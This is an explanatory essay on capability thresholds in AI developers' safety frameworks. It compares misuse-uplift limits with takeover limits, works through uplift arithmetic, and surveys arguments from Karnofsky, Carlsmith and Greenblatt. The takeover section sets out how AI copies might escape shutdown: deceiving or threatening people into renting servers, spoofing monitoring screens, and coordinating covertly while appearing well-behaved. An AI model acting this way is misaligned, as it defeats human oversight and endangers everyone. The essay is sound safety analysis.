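# Misuse uplift and takeover capability as limits of safe AI capability

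## What a capability threshold is and what it has to separate

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires a new response, such as stronger security around the model, a filter on what people can get it to do, or a halt to training. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in late 2023, and rules in California and the European Union now refer to them.

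A capability threshold is meant to separate AI systems that people can safely build and use from those they cannot. Two definitions of "too dangerous" are common. Under the misuse definition, a system is too dangerous once it gives meaningful help to people who want to cause mass harm. Under the takeover definition, it is too dangerous once it could itself defeat humanity. A system may reach one of these points before the other, so the upper limit of safe capability depends on which definition a developer or regulator adopts.

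### Why the limit is a level of ability

Capability thresholds draw the line at what an AI system can do, although people ultimately care about harm. Other industries often limit the risk of harm directly. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be a risk threshold. They would prefer to govern AI this way too, but nobody can yet estimate the numbers reliably, because advanced AI has no record comparable to the decades of data aviation regulators have on how aircraft fail.

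The compute threshold is at the other extreme. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can easily work out this number, even before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small model may have a harmful skill that a larger one lacks. A capability threshold is a compromise, since ability is closer to harm than compute is and easier to test than risk. This is why *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as the most common type.

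Capability thresholds are an imperfect measure of risk because how much harm an ability leads to also depends on how many malicious people can reach the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. They recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, using that to help place the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

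### If a model can do X, then Y must be in place

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards, which are measures applied to a model, such as refusal training, filters, access limits and security. It is usually a conditional promise. As Karnofsky (2024) puts it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if Y is not ready.

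Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. X is the ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y has two parts:

- The developer offers the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice.
- The developer stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

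Neither part is enough alone. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training entirely. A developer that cannot manage both parts should neither release nor store such a model. In practice, that developer should pause when tests show a model approaching the threshold, because once a model has clearly crossed it, the developer already has a model it cannot safely store.

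Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political, because people who think dangerous abilities are imminent and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same commitment. The first group expects it to bring strong safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than testing. The idea spread quickly. The evaluation nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of the frameworks include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of what their models can do.

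### Triggers and ceilings

The term "threshold" is used for both triggers and ceilings. A trigger calls for more safeguards, and a developer that reaches one adds them and continues. A ceiling is a level of capability that no system should pass under present conditions, so a developer that reaches one stops.

Karnofsky's weapons example is a trigger. Older safety regimes often combine triggers with ceilings. For example, British nuclear regulation, which Koessler and colleagues cite, treats a risk of death to a member of the public below one in a million per plant-year as broadly acceptable. Above that trigger, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The ceiling is one in ten thousand, above which the risk is unacceptable.

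METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general idea of a safety framework, contains an early proposal for a ceiling on AI. Most of its examples are triggers, but METR, then called ARC Evals, also considered AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly gain that ability. Adequate protection against such a system might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, whose timing could not be predicted, so METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause. Even this ceiling was conditional, because the pause would end once protective measures had improved enough.

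A capability threshold also limits capability, at least temporarily, when nobody knows how to build the safeguard it requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic committed in its first framework to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still pairs thresholds with mitigations, but it separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the world may be less safe. Whether one finds that argument persuasive or merely convenient, a threshold limits capability only if developers actually stop when they reach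 it.

### Two dangers under one name

The practice of testing for both kinds of danger together goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They proposed that developers test general-purpose models for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption.

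The paper's list has nine entries of different kinds. Weapons acquisition and cyber-offence are skills a terrorist would want. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use, is of little value to a terrorist but would help an AI system evade human oversight. So would self-proliferation, the ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. The paper's rule of thumb, which covers all nine, is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment".

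This is a sensible precaution, since a tester does not have to guess how the harm will come about. But the "and/or" combines two questions that can have different answers. A model that can talk a novice through making a pathogen may count as highly dangerous if misused but have no chance of overpowering humanity by itself.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Misuse uplift is how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what their existing tools allow. A model that only repeats what is in a library textbook provides almost no uplift. The misuse limit is the capability level at which the uplift becomes large enough to count as dangerous.

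Misalignment is an AI system's disposition to pursue aims its developers did not intend, and a system at any level of ability can have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but it was harmless because it could only move around a game. The worry is that a much more capable system could make the same sort of error.

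Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Definitions vary, and Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish a "passive" form, in which AI systems don't resist but people rely on them too heavily to steer them. They name three conditions for the active form: the AI has the necessary abilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

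A capability threshold concerns only what AI systems are able to do. This is why the takeover limit is defined conditionally, as the capability level at which AI systems would have a non-trivial chance of a successful takeover *if they tried*. Takeover here means the lasting seizure of decisive power over humanity, which is about the most extreme form of loss of control. A system beyond the takeover limit may behave perfectly well, but people would depend on that good behaviour because they could no longer be sure that the system would fail if it tried to take over.

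The first frameworks covered both dangers but did not always separate them. When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it named deliberate misuse by terrorists or states, and models that cause destruction by acting autonomously against their designers' intent. Its third safety level, ASL-3, then covered any system that either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. The same label therefore applied to a model useful to a bioterrorist and to one beginning to act on its own. METR published its general account a week later, crediting much of the design to Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the Shevlane paper. OpenAI released a framework before the end of the year.

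### The useful-but-safe range

The exact position of the limit matters because the abilities that make AI useful also tend to make it dangerous. If AI had no benefits, we could set the limit very low. The useful-but-safe range runs from the point where AI is capable enough to do the work people want to the point where it becomes dangerous.

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes one version of this range as a "sweet spot". At its lower edge, AI systems can radically improve humanity's ability to develop AI safely, judge its risks and restrain its development. At its upper edge, they can disempower humanity despite countermeasures, which include everything that restricts what an AI system could achieve if it turned against people, from a company's security to defences in the wider world. This upper edge is the takeover limit. Using a misuse limit instead would change the upper edge and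 the width of the range.

Suppose a single scale from 0 to 100 could measure capability, with useful work beginning at 40, the misuse limit at 50 and the takeover limit at 90. No such scale exists, because real systems excel at some hard tasks and do poorly at some easy ones.

| Definition of danger | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Takeover | 40 | 90 | 50 |
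| Misuse, if its limit were at 35 | 40 | 35 | none: the range is empty |

The range of capability that is both useful and safe is five times as wide under the takeover definition as under the misuse definition, even though the AI systems and the work are the same. A system at 70 is well above the misuse limit but well below the takeover limit, so two observers can agree about what it can do and still disagree about whether it is safe. If the misuse limit is lowered to 35, AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, and no system is both useful and safe under that definition, while the takeover range is still 50 points wide.

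The lower edge of each range depends on what work people want from the AI. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help rival parties coordinate at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. If the work people wanted required a capability of 60, the misuse range would be empty even with the limit back at 50, and the takeover range would shrink to 30. Countermeasures can raise the upper edge. If better cybersecurity and monitoring moved the takeover limit from 90 to 95, the takeover range would grow by five points without any change in the AI.

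The width of 10 also assumes that the misuse limit is a ceiling. If it is a trigger, a developer at 50 has to add safeguards but may go further if they work, so the useful-but-safe range extends past 50 to the point where the safeguards stop working. METR took this view of biological weapons in 2023. It argued that the relevant abilities would probably arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as help with medical research, and that a developer could keep offering the model if it could prevent harmful use and protect the weights from terrorists.

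AI could still cross a wide range quickly. Carlsmith doubts that humanity can count on staying in the sweet spot for long, because systems capable enough to do valuable safety research are probably also capable enough to speed up the development of their successors. How quickly AI crosses those 50 points depends partly on what people use it for in the meantime.

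## Setting the limit where AI helps attackers

The misuse limit of 50 on the invented scale was arbitrary. Developers have no such scale, so they set the limit by describing who would get help from a model, what it would let them do, and which older tools they could have used instead. They focus on this help because few people who want to cause mass harm have the skill to do it. A model that supplies the missing skill lowers what OpenAI calls the "barriers to entry", even if the model has no aims of its own.

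### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the "non-novel" weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and then deploy it. Anthropic responds with its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security.

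Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a much better equipped attacker, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs that is trying to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. With only the AI models of 2023, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold once it can replace that specialist at every stage from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it worries about. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

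OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
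| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

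A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High capability level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and it promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. Parts of the Critical definition go beyond helping attackers and cover models that can complete a synthesis or an attack by themselves. The attacker then contributes little except the intention and the equipment.

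These levels date from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it still judged a new model by the 2025 wording.

OpenAI also repeats the levels almost word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. That framework defines severe harm as starting at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI had derived the levels by calculating harm, this much lower bar for severe harm should have changed them, so it probably based them on a judgement about which abilities look alarming.

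Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, places a model at "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Cyber uplift level 1" has the same form and covers high-impact cyberattacks. "Harmful manipulation level 1", which Google labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for help with CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

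Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, each with scenarios that could lead to it. A model is High risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any scenario. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard can deal with that. The chemical and biological outcomes range from people with little skill obtaining known medium-impact weapons to experts with extensive resources making new biological weapons. The cyber outcomes include cheaper attacks on organisations with ordinary security, automated discovery of zero-days that would take human experts a month or more to find, and fraud on a far larger scale.

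The four documents are similar partly because their authors read one another's work. OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework for some of its criteria, and both OpenAI and Google refer to the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement that biology belongs on the list is therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

### Uplift as arithmetic

None of the four frameworks contains a worked calculation of uplift, although Google's phrase "additional expected harm" comes close to one. The simplest version multiplies three factors:

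> Added expected harm = number of would-be attackers × rise in each one's chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people want to release a deadly pathogen, each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, and each success kills a million people. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. If a new model raises each person's chance to one in 100,000, expected deaths rise to 10,000 a year, so the model's uplift is 9,000 deaths a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of the misuse would cut those added deaths to 450 a year.

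These figures are averages, and no actual year would match them. In most years nobody succeeds, with or without the model. The model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from about 0.1% to about 1%, or to a little under 0.15% with safeguards. Decades could pass without an attack even if the model had made one ten times as likely, so a developer cannot find the limit by waiting for casualty figures.

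Only the middle factor involves the model at all, and even that factor depends on what attackers could do before. Small changes elsewhere move the result a long way:

| What changes | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 9,000 |
| There are 100 would-be attackers instead of 1,000 | 900 |
| Faster detection and vaccines cut the deaths per success to 100,000 | 900 |
| Other tools had already raised each attacker's chance to 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 |
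| Safeguards stop 95% of the misuse | 450 |

The model is the same in every row, so a developer that sets a capability threshold is also making assumptions, usually unstated, about everything else in the table. If those assumptions are wrong or out of date, the threshold is in the wrong place even if every test of the model was accurate.

The formula also helps explain why the frameworks have separate thresholds for novices and experts. Help for novices matters because there are many of them, although they would mostly be making known weapons, while help for expert teams matters because of the harm each success could do. Suppose only ten teams in the world could develop a new pathogen, a model raises each team's yearly chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and a success kills ten million people. The model then adds an expected 90,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as in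 the first case, with a hundredth of the attackers. Safeguards may also be less effective against such teams, which have the time and money to work around them. This is roughly why Anthropic recommends that the industry meet a higher standard at the novel-weapons threshold.

The formula fits cyberattacks less well. One person can attack thousands of targets, and a model that makes each attempt cheaper mainly increases the number of attempts. This is why OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to bottlenecks and scale, and why Meta's cyber scenarios refer to cost and time. For cyberattacks, the first factor should be the number of attempts, which AI can raise even if the number of attackers stays the same.

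Developers measure the rise in attackers' chance of success from different starting points. OpenAI compares its biological High level with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares its novel-weapons threshold with the AI models of 2023, and Google compares its misuse levels with a world that has no generative AI. A fixed starting point prevents a new model from looking harmless just because it helps attackers only slightly more than last year's did. If developers compared each generation only with the one before, ten successive models could each improve attackers' chances by a quarter without any of them looking alarming, even though together they would multiply those chances more than ninefold.

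### How many thresholds concern misuse

Most of the thresholds developers set in these lists are for misuse, though the majority is smaller than a glance might suggest.

Of the four developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, each with four levels. The count below includes only the High and Critical levels, because OpenAI would not release a model that scored High after safeguards or continue developing one that scored Critical. For Anthropic's 2023 policy, the count includes the two ASL-3 conditions, catastrophic misuse and low-level autonomy. For Meta, it counts outcomes, because Meta applies the same High and Critical levels to all of them.

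| Framework | Misuse | The AI's own conduct, or AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total, 2023** | **7** | **3** |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (in force) | 4 | 2 |
| Google, 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta, current | 6 | 2 |
| **Total, now** | **16** | **9** |

Misuse accounted for 70% of the thresholds in 2023 and accounts for 64% now. There are too few thresholds for the change to mean much, and Meta's long list of outcomes raises the current figure. Half the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern misuse, and the same would be true of Google's without its exploratory level for manipulation. The count also covers only four of the twelve developers on METR's list.

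The categories also overlap. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds count as misuse here, but OpenAI also worries that a model with such skills could get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. At the High level, it requires safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company. Among the three categories OpenAI tracks, only cybersecurity triggers such safeguards, as the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. However, the company also promises a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that proves able to carry out long attacks without human direction. If OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds count as mixed, 14 of the 25 thresholds concern misuse alone.

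Google and OpenAI have moved in different directions on takeover risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave only illustrative levels for misalignment, with no rules attached. The 2026 version has a tracked level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control, and it sets conditions for accepting the remaining risk. In 2025, OpenAI split up its model autonomy category and kept thresholds only for AI that improves AI. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to "research categories", which have no High or Critical levels. OpenAI also removed the thresholds for persuasion and nuclear weapons in that revision, so it was not simply prioritising misuse risks.

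The premise that frameworks mostly set misuse thresholds is therefore correct for these four, by a modest margin. Developers also consider the dangers of AI acting on its own. Nine thresholds concern those dangers or the automation of AI research, but none describes an AI system able to take over.

### Why misuse gets the most thresholds

Developers state some of their reasons openly, and the best documented is that misuse is easier to specify and test. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with tools that predate advanced AI. Meta uses nearly the same list and requires that its experts be able to simulate a scenario. Biological weapons meet these criteria comfortably. The stages of making one are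 known, biologists can write test questions about each stage, and testers can compare the results with what people can do without AI.

Risks from AI acting on its own meet these criteria less easily. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to its research list because its accounts of how they would cause harm were not yet mature enough. Meta likewise calls its threat modelling for loss of control "nascent", and covers only two failures it thinks it can measure: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and to monitor it afterwards.

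The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that such a framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The criticism is fair. Measurability is a good reason to test for misuse first, because a threshold nobody can test for gives no warning. But a framework built on these criteria will contain mostly misuse thresholds whether or not misuse carries most of the risk, so the list of thresholds is not a ranking of dangers.

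OpenAI said in 2023 that it sorted risks by domain partly so that it could hire people who already knew each domain to build the tests. Meta says it has to work with government officials on some risks because they have knowledge it lacks. Biosecurity and computer security are long-established professions with their own methods, but no comparable profession studies AI takeover.

Expertise on a misuse risk encourages developers to set a threshold only when they can get access to that expertise. No misuse risk has deeper expertise behind it than nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI removed its nuclear thresholds in 2025. It argued that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings, and that attackers would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

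A further reason is that developers already have safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening its conversations, banning accounts and verifying users. OpenAI came close to giving this reason in 2023, when it wrote that separate categories allow tailored mitigations and so reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber level, because society can adapt and automate its defences, and because stricter security would slow innovation.

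An observer might suspect a commercial motive. A developer can satisfy a misuse threshold with a filter and keep selling the model, whereas a threshold for AI that nobody knows how to control might force it to stop. No developer gives this as a reason, and the frameworks alone are not enough to tell how much it matters. A commercial motive also doesn't explain why OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level, which covers biology and cybersecurity, extends to AI that fully automates AI research, since nobody could satisfy that threshold with a filter.

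Perhaps the most natural explanation for the emphasis is that misuse becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than takeover does. This is also an inference, because none of the four frameworks gives it as a reason. It is plausible because a human attacker already has the motive, the money and the ability to act physically, so the model has to supply only what is missing, while an AI system attempting a takeover would have to supply nearly everything itself.

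Recent events also suggest that misuse risks will come first. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. By February 2026 it had released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. If misuse does come first, it makes sense to write those thresholds first, but not to leave the later ones vague, because they need to be worked out before a model reaches them.

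### Is the limit too low?

Much of what a model could tell an attacker is already in textbooks, journals and online forums. One could object that a limit based on such help is too low and burdens legitimate biologists for very little gain in safety.

The thresholds already account for the objection that a model only repeats published information. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model Low if its information was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. In its current tiers for regulators, a model can find the relevant literature, give step-by-step guidance and troubleshoot common failures and still be in the lowest tier. The next tier begins where the model's help resembles talking to a specialist, would be hard for a non-specialist to find in manuals or online, and gets a failed procedure working. Novices lack mostly this practical knowledge, which experienced people pick up at the bench and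 seldom write down. If a model offers nothing beyond published sources, it has not reached the threshold, and the objection is a reason to question how someone tested the model rather than to move the threshold.

The objection has more force against the way developers apply their thresholds. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is prudent, but it means that safeguards start at a lower level of capability than the threshold's wording describes, so honest users face restrictions sooner. How much lower that level is depends on what uplift trials with real people find.

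A related objection is that restricting one's own model seems pointless if a rival already offers the same help with no safeguards. All three frameworks that address this objection leave some room for it. Google's framework lets it count the availability of similar, less protected models as a reason to accept a release. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

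Each company can validly make this argument, but the result is bad when they all act on it. Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards. The added deaths are still 9,000, since an attacker needs only one model, and each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would save nobody. Suppose instead that each company adds safeguards that stop 95% of attackers. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries every model has a 23% chance of getting past at least one company's safeguards, so about 2,000 added deaths remain. Google is right that these measures work best when the whole industry adopts them. Under a fixed baseline, each company must at least admit that its model has crossed the threshold before it points to its rivals.

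### Is it a limit at all?

Every misuse threshold in these frameworks allows a developer to continue once its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI notes in its 2025 revision that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Google requires misuse safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders, and until then it can use the model internally and keep developing it. When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it judged the new safeguards sufficient and planned to release the model. These thresholds are triggers in the sense used earlier, and it is a misreading to cite them as the point where AI becomes too capable to build.

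They can still turn into ceilings, because more capable models need better safeguards. Suppose society tolerates the 450 added deaths a year left over in the first example, where safeguards had to stop 95% of the misuse. If a later model raises each attacker's chance of success to one in 10,000, the added deaths without safeguards come to 99,000 a year, and safeguards have to stop more than 99.5% of the misuse to keep the number at 450. At one in 1,000, they have to stop more than 99.95%. Each tenfold rise in attackers' chances cuts the share of misuse that safeguards can miss to about a tenth. The ceiling is the point where developers can no longer improve their safeguards fast enough.

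In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring catch some of the rest, so the combined figure should be higher. But the tests may not reflect what determined attackers can do, since attackers can try again the next day.

Averages can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. A filter that stops 95% of attackers probably misses the most competent ones, who were already more likely to succeed. If the most capable 50 of the 1,000 attackers account for half of the added risk and all of them get through, 4,500 added deaths remain, instead of the 450 that would remain if every attacker posed the same risk.

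All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights, since safeguards do little against anyone who has them. Google argues that theft is a limited worry at its CBRN level, because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That argument does not apply to a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone can download them. Safeguards then stop almost no misuse, so the threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards at a company with secret weights instead limits what this developer can safely release.

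## Setting the limit where AI could defeat humanity

Takeover would not require the human attacker that misuse thresholds assume, someone who wants to cause harm and needs help. The takeover limit depends on how capable AI systems would have to be to defeat humanity, and they may not have to be superhuman.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. If he is right, the limit could be near human ability. It would be far higher if takeover required an AI with all the "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined, which include hacking into software across the world, manipulating people and developing weapons that overpower armies.

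Karnofsky starts with one AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described powerful AI similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a system with no body that can act through any computer interface. Karnofsky assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could then run many copies. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

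The calculation is a single division:

> Copies that can run for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and a copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> a year. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, comparable to the workforce of a large country. If training took only 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each copy used the same amount of computation, it could run about 30,000, comparable to the staff of a large company. The real figure could be well above 30,000, because a model that takes fewer operations to train would probably take fewer to run too, and its owner may have other computers. Still, the starting number of copies depends heavily on how developers reach human-level AI. Karnofsky expects that number could grow, because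 the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

Karnofsky acknowledges that takeover would be harder if people could switch off the servers, and in an appendix he describes how AI systems might get round this. They would need some property where nobody could shut them down. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or exploit security holes so that a company's screens show its AI working normally while the machines do something else. From there they could make money, recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computers. In the meantime most of them would behave well, much as a population on the verge of revolt mostly avoids isolated attacks on its government. Karnofsky therefore expects some warning signs but doubts that people could reliably act on them in time.

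Karnofsky leaves the question of motive for later and asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, so his argument is not a forecast. It depends heavily on that supposition. He argues that even if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power among them does not help if the AI systems side with each other against people. That is true, but it leaves open whether they would. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AI systems at different companies to coordinate.

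AI of human ability may be well below the takeover limit if its copies cannot coordinate, but close to the limit or past it if they can. A developer therefore can't locate the limit by examining one copy of one model, since the number of copies and their relations with other AI systems matter as much as what each copy can do.

### The sweet spot and the zone beyond it

The takeover limit is the upper edge of Carlsmith's sweet spot, one version of the useful-but-safe range. Carlsmith requires that disempowering humanity is "not an option" for the AI systems, meaning that they have no way of doing it that would succeed with non-trivial probability. Systems can meet this condition because they are too weak, because countermeasures block them, or because they are not the kind of system that makes and carries out its own plans, however good they are at mathematics or biology.

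Some people doubt that a sweet spot exists. If it does, Carlsmith regards it as an especially good place to slow down. Suppose the world can pause AI development for only one year. If it pauses before the sweet spot, people will do most of that year's safety work. If it pauses inside the sweet spot, AI systems can do much of the work as well. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thinks that AI of human ability could do as much work in a few months as millions of people do in a year. If the world pauses later, it has to get the work from systems that could already disempower everyone.

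Part of the work would go into raising the limit through countermeasures. Carlsmith suggests that AI could check large amounts of code for security, watch for AI systems operating without permission, and detect attempts to manipulate people. Well-behaved AI systems competing in the ordinary economy would also leave a rogue system fewer easy opportunities to gain money and influence, though he doubts this is the best focus for safety efforts.

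Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems there are in a position to disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger is greater when the systems have more routes to takeover, when each route is easier, and when fewer systems have to cooperate. Humanity is safer if a takeover would need thousands of AI systems at five rival companies to act together than if a single system could do it alone.

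Carlsmith treats his upper edge as a limit only for now, and thinks people could eventually enter this zone if they get better at shaping what AI systems want. He expects that restricting what AI systems are able to do will eventually stop being enough, because restricting a superhuman strategist requires superhuman monitoring. If people build superintelligent agents, which he stresses they need not do, they will probably have to rely at least partly on the agents' motives.

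### A dispute over "takeover-capable"

"Non-trivial" is vague. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to define more precisely when an AI becomes "takeover-capable", and a commenter challenged him.

Greenblatt first defined an AI as takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, assuming that it tried and that no other actor had powerful AI. He counted indirect routes, such as escaping and building a stronger AI that it controlled, or helping its developers or a foreign adversary of the United States seize power.

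The commenter objected that the limit depended too much on assuming that nobody else had powerful AI. Any leading AI company or American adversary that alone could develop such systems would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world, and might well have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it wanted to. Because helping such an actor counted, the AI of 2025 might already qualify, even though it had no prospect of defeating anyone by itself. The commenter thought the best fix was to require that the AI systems themselves end up holding the power, with or without human help, which would clearly exclude the systems of 2025.

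Greenblatt accepted that his definition was a problem and offered another. An AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. For example, an AI secretly running copies of itself inside OpenAI would qualify only once outsiders could no longer defeat it with measures such as forcing the company to improve its security. An AI would also qualify if it would let a group of people take over almost at once and then resist any intervention. Once an AI is takeover-capable, making the danger clear to the world would be much less useful.

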